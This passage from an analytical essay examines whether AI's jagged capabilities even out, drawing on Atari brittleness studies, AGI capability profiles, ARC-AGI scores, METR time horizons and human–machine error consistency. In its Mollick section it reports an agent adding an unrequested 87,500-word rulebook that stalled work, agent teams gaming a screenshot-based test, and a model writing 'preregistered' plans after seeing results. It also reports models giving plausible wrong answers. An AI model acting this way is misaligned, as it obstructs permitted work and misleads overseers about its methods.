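Learning did not cure brittleness by itself. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, then changed the game and tested the network without further training. When they moved the paddle up a few pixels, the network averaged 0.6 points. Their own program, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and uses them to plan, averaged 41.

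This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Kansky and colleagues were promoting a rival method, trained the network on only 200,000 frames, and didn't report how well it played ordinary Breakout. A network that had never learned the game properly would also have scored badly.

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained a network on a game for 43 million frames, after which it scored 302 points. When they added harmless decorations to the background (a rectangle, a moving square, green lines or diagonals), it scored between 0 and 3. Training it further on the decorated game took at least as long as training a new network from scratch.

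Gamrian and Goldberg then trained a second network to redraw each decorated frame to look like the original game. With these redrawn frames, the same player scored between 300 and 362 without further training. It still had its skill, but could use it only on the kind of picture it had been trained on.

An agent might still do worse on an altered game because the game is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by making most of the altered games easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. More than 120 volunteers practised one of fifteen games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a modified version. On average, people did better on the modified version in thirteen of the games. Every kind of network tested did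 worse on most of the modified versions. The most robust, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on ten of the fifteen, although it still averaged above expert human level across a larger set of modified games.

In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, a network can win for the wrong reason. The computer opponent always moves its paddle up or down with the ball, so a network can infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. Earlier research found that networks did this and played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. People would hardly notice such a change because they watch the ball.

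The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the volunteers had spent their lives looking at objects and knew that a parked car is safer than a moving one. A network trained only on Breakout could not have learned whether a green line matters, because no such line appeared in its training. Blüml and colleagues also tested programs that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, a remedy similar to the one Kansky and colleagues had recommended. The lists protected the programs against changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance badly.

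### One weakness or several

These failures had different causes and needed different remedies. MYCIN lacked knowledge, and a programmer could have corrected its advice on cholera by adding the right concepts and rules. The Breakout network could not transfer its skill to a new setting, and redrawing the picture restored its play. The Pong networks had learned to watch the opponent, whose movements happened to be a useful cue, and developers could vary the opponent during training until this stopped working. Adversarial examples in image recognition may need another remedy.

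These are several weaknesses rather than one, so the history looks more like a series of separate problems, some of which engineers know how to reduce. A single weakness that had survived fifty years of research would count against the view that AI's uneven abilities are a passing stage.

A supporter of the lasting view can still point out that each system depended on a condition its makers never stated because it had always held: a doctor would think of the diarrhoea, the background would stay plain, the opponent would follow the ball. Any finite set of rules or training examples leaves some conditions like this untested, which is a good reason to expect new kinds of AI to fail in unexpected places.

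It isn't yet a reason to expect them to fail more than people do, because people rely on unstated conditions too. The volunteers got worse at Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed, though Blüml and colleagues think tiredness may partly explain the decline.

### Whether a wider domain would end the pattern

The argument from history also leaves out how much AI systems' domains have grown. MYCIN handled two groups of infections. Deep reinforcement learning could master dozens of games, but each trained network usually played only one, so the method was broader, but each finished system was arguably as narrow as MYCIN. A single trained language model, by contrast, can discuss cholera, write code and explain the rules of Breakout. Language models also learned from text much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat's team had tried to enter by hand.

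A wider domain can make failures much rarer. Suppose a system does a task well only if twenty features of the situation are all familiar to it, and each is familiar 95% of the time, independently of the others. All twenty will be familiar in only 36% of cases. If each is familiar 99% of the time, the system can handle 82% of cases, and at 99.9% it can handle 98%. Modest improvements in breadth could therefore remove most brittleness fairly quickly, which favours the view that it is transient.

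The remaining 2% could still do a lot of harm. A doctor who knew that MYCIN was narrow would check its advice, but few people keep checking a system that is right 98 times out of 100. McCarthy's second complaint, that programs don't recognise their own limits, therefore becomes more important as failures become rarer. Users also tend to give better systems harder work, which again brings the systems close to the limits of what they can do.

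Melanie Mitchell takes a more pessimistic view of this history. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she describes how researchers repeatedly mistook success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence, then ran into the same obstacle, machines' lack of common sense. She thinks the brittleness of deep learning continues this pattern. In her view, machines could learn to do more tasks without getting any closer to general intelligence.

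One objection to Mitchell's argument is that it predates the current language models. It works well against a chess program, whose skill is no help with anything else, but less well against a single system that keeps getting broader. Current models also don't lack common sense in the way MYCIN did. Mitchell has since argued, however, that a model may have the knowledge and still fail to use it when someone rewords a question. That would be a failure of transfer, like the Breakout network's, and breadth reduces such failures only if training covers enough of the variation.

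A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much the history can prove. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will also happen on all of the next *m* is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Suppose expert systems, game-playing networks and language models count as three kinds of AI, all of them brittle. The chance that the next kind will be brittle is then 4/5, or 80%. The chance that the next ten kinds will all be brittle is 4/14, or about 29%, and it falls towards zero as the number of new kinds grows. These figures are only an illustration, because people know other things about AI, but they show why the same record supports the moderate form of the lasting view much better than the strong form. The first three kinds took about fifty years to arrive. At that pace, the coming decades would bring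 perhaps two more, and the chance that both would be brittle is 67%. Faster research would produce more new kinds in the same period, making it more likely that at least one would not be brittle.

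## Whether capability profiles even out as models improve

Expert systems, game-playing networks and language models make a very short series to forecast from. Successive language models make a longer one, and with enough data researchers could check whether the gap between a model's strongest and weakest abilities has narrowed from one model to the next. This requires giving old and new models the same tasks, which often doesn't happen. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collects the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Of the 546 possible scores, only 246 exist. The oldest models were never tested on later benchmarks, and developers have mostly stopped reporting older benchmarks for new models. Only 19 models have scores on all five of the main benchmarks. Those five cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, areas where language models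 are strong, so even this complete part of the record provides little evidence about their weak spots.

### Ten abilities in GPT-4 and GPT-5

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on abilities where AI is weak as well as those where it is strong. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI by their definition.

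| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On catching up, the table is encouraging for the transient view. Seven of the ten abilities improved in about two years, none got worse, and GPT-5 has full marks in two. But the abilities did not even out. The standard deviation of the ten scores is 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5, so the spread grew slightly. (This isn't the jaggedness index, because the scores are points out of 10 and not human standard deviations.)

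The increase in standard deviation comes entirely from storing long-term memories. Both models scored 0 on this ability because they fail at tasks such as recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Without that ability, the standard deviation hardly changes, from 2.7 to 2.6. The other weak abilities improved a lot. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 17 were in reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored 0. GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so part of this gain came from giving the model new kinds of input, which fits Demis Hassabis's idea that the unevenness comes from missing parts.

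A fall in the ratio of the spread to the average score doesn't by itself show that jaggedness is fading. The ratio fell from 0.99 to 0.55, but it would fall even if every ability rose by the same number of points, which would leave the gaps between abilities unchanged.

The table probably understates how uneven GPT-5's abilities were, for two reasons that can also distort the jaggedness index. First, its scores are capped, so a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 for mathematics as GPT-5. Second, each row averages over narrower skills, which hides the gaps between them. GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words. In working memory, it got full marks for text and none for sound.

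*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates these scores so that a strength can't make up for a weakness. It uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50%. The ordinary average is about 44%, but the geometric mean is only 1.9%. It would be exactly 0, but the calculation apparently replaces the zero with a tiny number. A low score reduces the result much more when scores are multiplied than when they are added, as with the two imaginary creatures in the comparison with evolution.

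In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) makes a related criticism of the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn 9 points even if it retained nothing from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They write that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile instead of just the total.

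They also warn of "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths can hide its weaknesses. A model with no long-term memory can reread everything relevant each time, if it fits in the context window. A model that misremembers facts can look them up. These workarounds make the system more useful, but in their view also create a brittle illusion of general ability, because rereading becomes slow and expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A supporter of the transient view may reply that people also write things down and look things up. The disagreement is partly about whether to test the model or the system that people use, a question the puzzles below also raise.

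In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which allows just one comparison, between two models that are now old. Their task list describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can score a newer model, but two people might give the same model different scores.

### A second list, without scores

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful way to draw up a capability profile. It also divides thinking into ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning, suppressing impulses and switching between approaches.

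In their procedure, researchers first give the system many tasks for each ability, using unpublished questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults the system beats on each ability. A system that scores below the median person on even one ability probably has a weakness that will matter in practice. If it beats 99% of people on all ten abilities, it matches almost anyone in the sample on every one.

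This would be a good test of catching up but a weaker test of evening out, because percentages also have a ceiling, at 100.

The profiles that Burnell and colleagues print belong to three hypothetical systems, so they don't show how uneven any real model is. One obstacle to measuring real models is that researchers have useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge, but large gaps in their tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026 Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of these four abilities and of executive functions.

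Those gaps could bias any estimate of the spread. Developers can most easily improve what they can measure, as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI concedes, so the abilities without good tests may well be the ones that lag. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for metacognition, so if GPT-5 was poor at judging its own work, its score of 57 would barely reflect that.

### Puzzles that people find easy

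Researchers can also look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, then see how long the difference lasts, rather than try to cover every ability. The ARC-AGI tests take this approach. The first two versions consist of coloured grids that change according to a hidden rule. The puzzles in the jaggedness-index example came from the first. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, describes the third version as a set of unfamiliar games, similar to video games, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan ahead. The foundation keeps some of the games secret so that nobody can memorise them, and reports that people find the games easy and even fun.

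| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Language models took roughly five years to master the first version of ARC-AGI. On the second, they went from almost nothing to 77% in under a year, although cheaper systems scored much lower. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Scores on the third version were at first so low that they hardly distinguished one model from another. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored lower than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached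 62.7% in early September.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the lower score comes from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models, which works the same way for every company's models. The higher score comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the context window, which affect what information remains available to the model during a game. These features raised the score by 37 points without any change to the model.

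Whether GPT-6 Astra has caught up with people on these games therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because users deal with the whole. They admit the awkward implication that a person would become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But people manage their own memory during a game without outside help, so it seems fair to let a machine do the same with its built-in tools.

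The 37 points also suggest that much of what looked like a weakness in exploring and planning was a weakness in keeping track of a long game, which engineers could repair with software outside the model. That supports the view that a gap can look deep until somebody finds the right fix. But it doesn't show that the model itself has lost the weakness, because the score dropped again on the standard harness.

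All three tests are strong evidence that models catch up, but weak evidence that their capability profiles even out. Each gap closed, and each closed faster than the one before. However, each test was also famous, and a company can train on similar games even if the test's own games are secret. We may therefore learn little about unpublicised weaknesses from a quick rise in scores on a well-known test. And because ARC Prize looks for new tasks that current models fail, scores on every version will start low for as long as such tasks exist.

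### Rates of progress in different domains

It helps to measure many kinds of work in one unit when checking whether the spread is shrinking, and METR uses time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended this measure from software to other fields. In programming, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required using a computer through its screen and mouse, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

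An AI system can reach a given level of ability in every field without its abilities evening out. Suppose its horizon is 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for computer use, and both double every four months. After a year, the horizons are 800 and 16 minutes. The programming horizon is still 50 times as long, and the difference has grown from 98 to 784 minutes. But computer use reaches any given horizon only about 23 months after programming does, so people who need a system that can handle eight-hour tasks in both fields will get one without a very long wait for the second ability.

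Some domains improve more slowly. METR estimated that Tesla's driving software improved by 0.6 doublings a year. Compared with a field that doubles every four months, it would fall behind by a further factor of about five each year. Yann LeCun's example of the 17-year-old driver concerns this kind of case. However, METR considers the data for individual domains noisy, and most of these benchmarks were not designed to measure time.

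Since then, AI systems have become much better at using computers. When OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks in ordinary programs, came out in 2024, the best system scored about 12%, compared with 72% for people. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 put the best score at about 66%. That is nearly the human level, but the tasks usually take a person only a few minutes, so the result doesn't show that an AI system can do a full day of computer work.

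Robot control may be catching up too. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 has become substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than the other general models tested and most systems built specially for robots. If outside researchers confirm this, it would support the argument from scale, because a general model would have improved at a weak ability without specific training. For now, this is a company's account of its own product, and beating other robot controllers is a much lower standard than matching human dexterity.

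### Mistakes on easy questions

A model can reach a high average and still be unreliable on tasks that everyone finds easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this on several model families, up to GPT-4, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They gave the models additions, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and exercises in rearranging information, and estimated how difficult people would find each item.

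The models did better on items that people find easier, but users couldn't fully trust the answers at any level of difficulty. Making the models larger and training them to follow instructions helped mainly with harder items, so errors on easy ones remained. Later models also tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions they couldn't answer, which earlier models had often avoided answering, and people who checked the answers frequently missed the mistakes.

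The 2024 study was good evidence against a simple version of the argument from scale, in which general improvement fixes the easy cases first, but it is now out of date. Its models came before the ones that reason at length, and although it found errors on simple sums, Hendrycks and colleagues have since given GPT-5 full marks for arithmetic.

AI systems still got some easy questions wrong after solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes a question that the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman put to leading chatbots some months later. He told them that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They advised him to walk. They seem to have answered the more common question of how to travel a short distance, even though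 any of them could have explained that the car has to be at the shop to be repaired.

In late November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test for failures of this kind. It checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or changed slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). Repetition matters because small error rates add up, as they did with the ten additions. If its mistakes are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time would get through ten attempts without an error only about 82% of the time, while most adults would get all ten right.

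### What Claude Fable 5.2 still gets wrong

Ethan Mollick thinks the remaining problems are now of a different kind. In a November 2026 essay on One Useful Thing, he describes several projects he gave to Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, before its public release. He calls the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He writes that the model's jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe.

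Much of Mollick's report describes how well the model performed. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games that worked on the first try. He also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about planned parks and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had handed it in.

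The gaps appeared in taste and judgement. Mollick asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, a website for a fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, the model produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered that didn't take into account what Auden had written about the poem. The model could fix each fault in minutes once Mollick had pointed it out, but it didn't identify any of them on its own.

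Something similar happened when the model wrote an academic paper. It found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its registration fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick considers the research design clever and the draft better, on a first reading, than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper is 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to preregister its methods, which means publishing them before looking at the results, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. This is more serious than bad taste, because preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their methods after seeing results.

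The largest project had the strangest failure. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells this part of the essay. Mollick had the model direct teams of AI agents that built small three-dimensional worlds in code. They made 328 in two days, but the quality varied and some teams had picked the same idea, so he told the model to stop building and polish what it had. The agents set up a test in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one in a blind vote on twelve screenshots. Teams then began to improve only what those screenshots showed. The agent in charge banned the practice and tightened the rules, then added a rule for every new problem. Twelve days later it had a rulebook of 204 sections and about 87,500 words that nobody had asked for, and approving one new world took almost a day.

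Mollick had the model set up a second team to review the process, as outside consultants would. Output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day, with most of the quality checks still in place. So the model could fix the problem when somebody told it to review the process. Nearly every project had critics and fact-checkers among its agents, but they only found faults and added patches, without checking whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun.

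These are one person's experiences with one model. Mollick chose the projects, had no comparison group of human experts, and acknowledges that his instruction to polish was vague. He also stopped the business before finding out whether the model could run it, so he did not test the weakness he had illustrated a year earlier with a vending machine. Long creative projects are also a poor way to look for simple errors, which may turn up only once in fifty attempts. His essay is good evidence that such errors no longer dominate an expert's experience of the best model, but tests like Google DeepMind's new one are needed to measure how often they still occur.

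The faults he found belong largely to metacognition and executive functions, two of the abilities for which Google was offering prizes because they lacked good tests. A model could therefore score steadily higher and more evenly on every established benchmark without this gap narrowing. The gap is also harder for users to notice. Anyone can see that a car has to be at the repair shop, but only an economist who has read all 182 pages can tell that they contain one good paper of ordinary length.

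Some of these faults may not count as jaggedness, because many people also find it hard to cut their own work, and organisations bury themselves in rules. Mollick remarks that if creating a bureaucracy disqualified someone from general intelligence, many of us would fail too. The combination of strengths and faults is more clearly unlike a person's, because someone who could design that study would normally realise without being told that nobody will read a paper of that length. Mollick predicted in an earlier One Useful Thing essay that jaggedness would remain a big part of AI, but he now sounds less certain. In a line quoted in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026), he calls the present phase exciting but wonders, "a bit anxiously, how long it will last".

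## Whether machines come to err and represent the world as people do

Scores alone can't show whether machines are becoming more like people, because two systems with the same score may make different mistakes. Vision researchers have for years compared the mistakes that machines and people make, and they have also compared what happens inside networks and brains. Most of their data concern one narrow skill, naming the object in a picture, and there is less evidence on language models.

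### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency is how far two systems agree on which items they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Researchers measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent.

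Suppose a person and a model each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 pictures, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. They then share five of their ten mistakes, compared with the one expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they missed the same ten pictures and about −0.11 if they had no mistakes in common.

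*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. If two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce their level of agreement. A κ of 0.44 is what we would see if the model copied the person's result on 44% of the pictures and worked independently on the rest.

The measure becomes very noisy near perfect accuracy. Suppose the person and the model each get one picture out of 100 wrong. κ is 1 if they miss the same picture and about −0.01 if they miss different ones. If only one of them makes mistakes, κ is 0 regardless of how many, and if neither does, the formula divides zero by zero. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials and tasks hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and never above 90%. Even with 400 trials, the margin of uncertainty can be 0.2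 wide.

Unequal accuracy also limits κ, because a machine can't share mistakes it doesn't make. Suppose that, of 100 pictures, a person gets 75 right and a machine gets 95 right. Even if all five of the machine's mistakes are among the person's 25, κ is only 0.27. A machine that becomes more accurate than people will therefore tend to look less human by this measure, even if it makes mistakes only on pictures that people also get wrong.

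Finally, κ doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a machine mistakes it for a car, this counts as agreement.

### People and vision models on the same pictures

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people with sixteen standard image-recognition networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair. Both people and networks name ordinary photographs correctly about 96% of the time, which leaves few mistakes to compare, so most of the pictures were unusual. Some were line drawings or black silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people each judged 1,280 of these mixed pictures.

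| Pair compared on the mixed pictures | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a widely used later network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The fair standard for a machine is 0.331 rather than 1, because people don't agree perfectly with one another. The networks scored far below 0.331. Their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, made no difference to how closely their mistakes resembled people's on mixed pictures or line drawings. More accurate networks made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes, but less like people's on ordinary photographs.

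The networks agreed with one another far more than people did. The highest agreement between any two networks was on the line drawings (κ = 0.793), although one had 18 layers of processing and the other had 121.

A year later Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people on seventeen kinds of altered picture and tested 52 models. By then the best models named the pictures at least as accurately as people on most kinds, though people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, made the mistakes most like people's, with a κ of 0.281. ResNet-50 scored 0.208, higher than in the earlier study because the average now covered many other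 kinds of picture.

Training on more data made models' mistakes more like people's for some kinds of picture but not for others. People were still more accurate than the models on five kinds, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, and on these the models closest to human accuracy also made the mistakes that most resembled people's. Models had overtaken people on the other twelve kinds, where the more accurate models made mistakes that were no more like people's. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, learned from 300 million pictures and was 83% accurate, but its κ with people was only 0.169.

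This is the best evidence that machines can grow more like people as they improve, though part of the effect may come from how κ is calculated. A machine's maximum possible κ rises as its accuracy approaches a person's and falls after surpassing it, which is roughly the pattern that Geirhos and colleagues found. Machines might therefore resemble people most when the two are equally accurate.

When Klein and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in these results, the gap of roughly 0.2 between human–human and human–machine agreement held up, but most of the differences between individual models did not. CLIP still ranked first, although no model's score was clearly separate from those ranked next to it. The evidence that more data helps is somewhat stronger, because it comes from comparing whole groups of models.

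The 2021 study also found that networks' mistakes generally depended more on their training pictures than on their design. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different design but learned from the same photographs. Its κ with another ResNet-50, which had learned from photographs repainted in the style of paintings, was only 0.10. On silhouettes, the two values were nearly equal (0.71 and 0.67). Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks pick up the same shortcuts when they learn from the same data. The finding counts against the claim that minds have different profiles because their architectures differ, though all these networks are much closer in design to one another than to a brain.

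### More accurate, and less like a primate

Two systems can misidentify the same picture for different reasons, so researchers have also compared which parts of a picture each one relies on. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) took their human data mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which players marked the parts of a picture that would help a computer partner recognise the object. The players covered nearly 200,000 pictures. The researchers calculated which pixels most influenced each network's decision, then scored how closely these matched the parts people had marked. A score of 100% meant that a network matched people as well as people matched one another.

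People mostly marked an animal's face or the working part of a tool, such as the blade of a shovel. Networks gave more weight to the background. The best match with people among 84 networks was 38%, for a network of middling accuracy. ConvNext, the most accurate network, got 85.8% of the pictures right but matched people only 22%, no better than a network that got 63% right. Half of the networks matched people no better than a single averaged map, which mostly marks the middle of the picture.

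A second experiment tested how people and networks use the parts of a picture they rely on. In it, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Again, the more accurate networks behaved less like people.

These maps are an imperfect guide to what a network is doing. Geirhos and colleagues had already warned that some methods of visualising a network's reasons had proved misleading. Fel and colleagues add that many ImageNet labels are wrong, so the latest gains in accuracy may partly come from shortcuts that work only on that dataset. If so, the networks would be becoming less humanlike without getting better at recognising images in general.

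Brain recordings, which don't depend on such maps, support the same conclusion. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested how well the activity inside 135 networks could predict the firing of neurons in two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps primates recognise objects. In the early years of deep learning, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' firing better, which had raised hopes that engineers would work out how vision works as a by-product. Among the newer networks, the more accurate ones predicted it worse. The recordings covered only 14 pictures per monkey, but three other sets of recordings showed the same trend.

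In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) update the comparison to cover hundreds of networks and put the turning point at around 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks at that level could explain about half of the variation in the monkeys' neural responses, and more accurate ones explained less. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects more accurately than people do, matched the neurons about as well as a small network from 2019.

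Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' patterns of mistakes had become more human as accuracy rose. For a time, at least, machine vision seems to have grown more like human vision in its mistakes and less like it in the evidence it relied on.

Training can reduce these differences. Fel and colleagues built a training method, the neural harmonizer, that penalises a network for relying on parts of a picture other than those people marked. One network's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and it became about 4% more accurate. In the monkey study, networks trained this way predicted the activity of neurons better than any of the others. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the mismatch comes much more from the training and the data than from the architecture. If so, machines will see as people do only if they are trained to. The method needs a lot of human data, however, and Fel's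 team couldn't say how far it would help a model as large as CLIP.

These networks only name objects, whereas today's commercial models describe whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compares people with nine such models from 2017 to 2025, notes that few researchers have checked which kinds of mistakes have become rarer. It is unclear whether the decline Linsley's team found has continued in current models.

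### Language models that fail together

Researchers have mostly compared language models with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. No public information connects the two, but agreement that close seems more likely to come from a common origin than from two models developing the same errors independently.

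Newer models behave in much the same way on more specialised questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of fifteen models. On questions that several of them missed, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the fifteen was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question had four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The models did no better than this, which shows how strongly their mistakes overlap.

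So machines may be growing more like one another without growing more like people. That would fit the vision results, in which networks agreed with one another much more than with people. There are two reasons to be careful about this interpretation.

Some of the shared mistakes may not be mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 models' answers to a test of over 12,000 questions, 160 of which no model answered correctly. Each question had ten options, so if the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. When all 37 models choose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. This could also help explain why more accurate models agree more in their errors. They make fewer slips, so faulty or misleading questions account for a larger share of the errors that remain.

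People might make these mistakes too. The Colombian study attributes many of the shared errors to attractive wrong options, which examiners write to catch people. The leaderboard figures alone can't show whether people make the same mistakes, so researchers would have to give them the same questions and record which wrong answers they choose.

The limited evidence comparing people with language models is mixed. The 2024 study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that models did better on items that people find easier, but still failed on some very easy ones. This suggests that people and models find roughly the same things difficult, with some exceptions. One would expect this of systems that learned from human writing but have no experience of everyday physical tasks.

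### One world, one representation?

Supporters of the transient view have a theoretical reason to expect machines to become more like people, called representational convergence. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space. Inputs that the network treats as similar lie near each other. Representations converge when different systems come to place the same inputs at similar relative distances.

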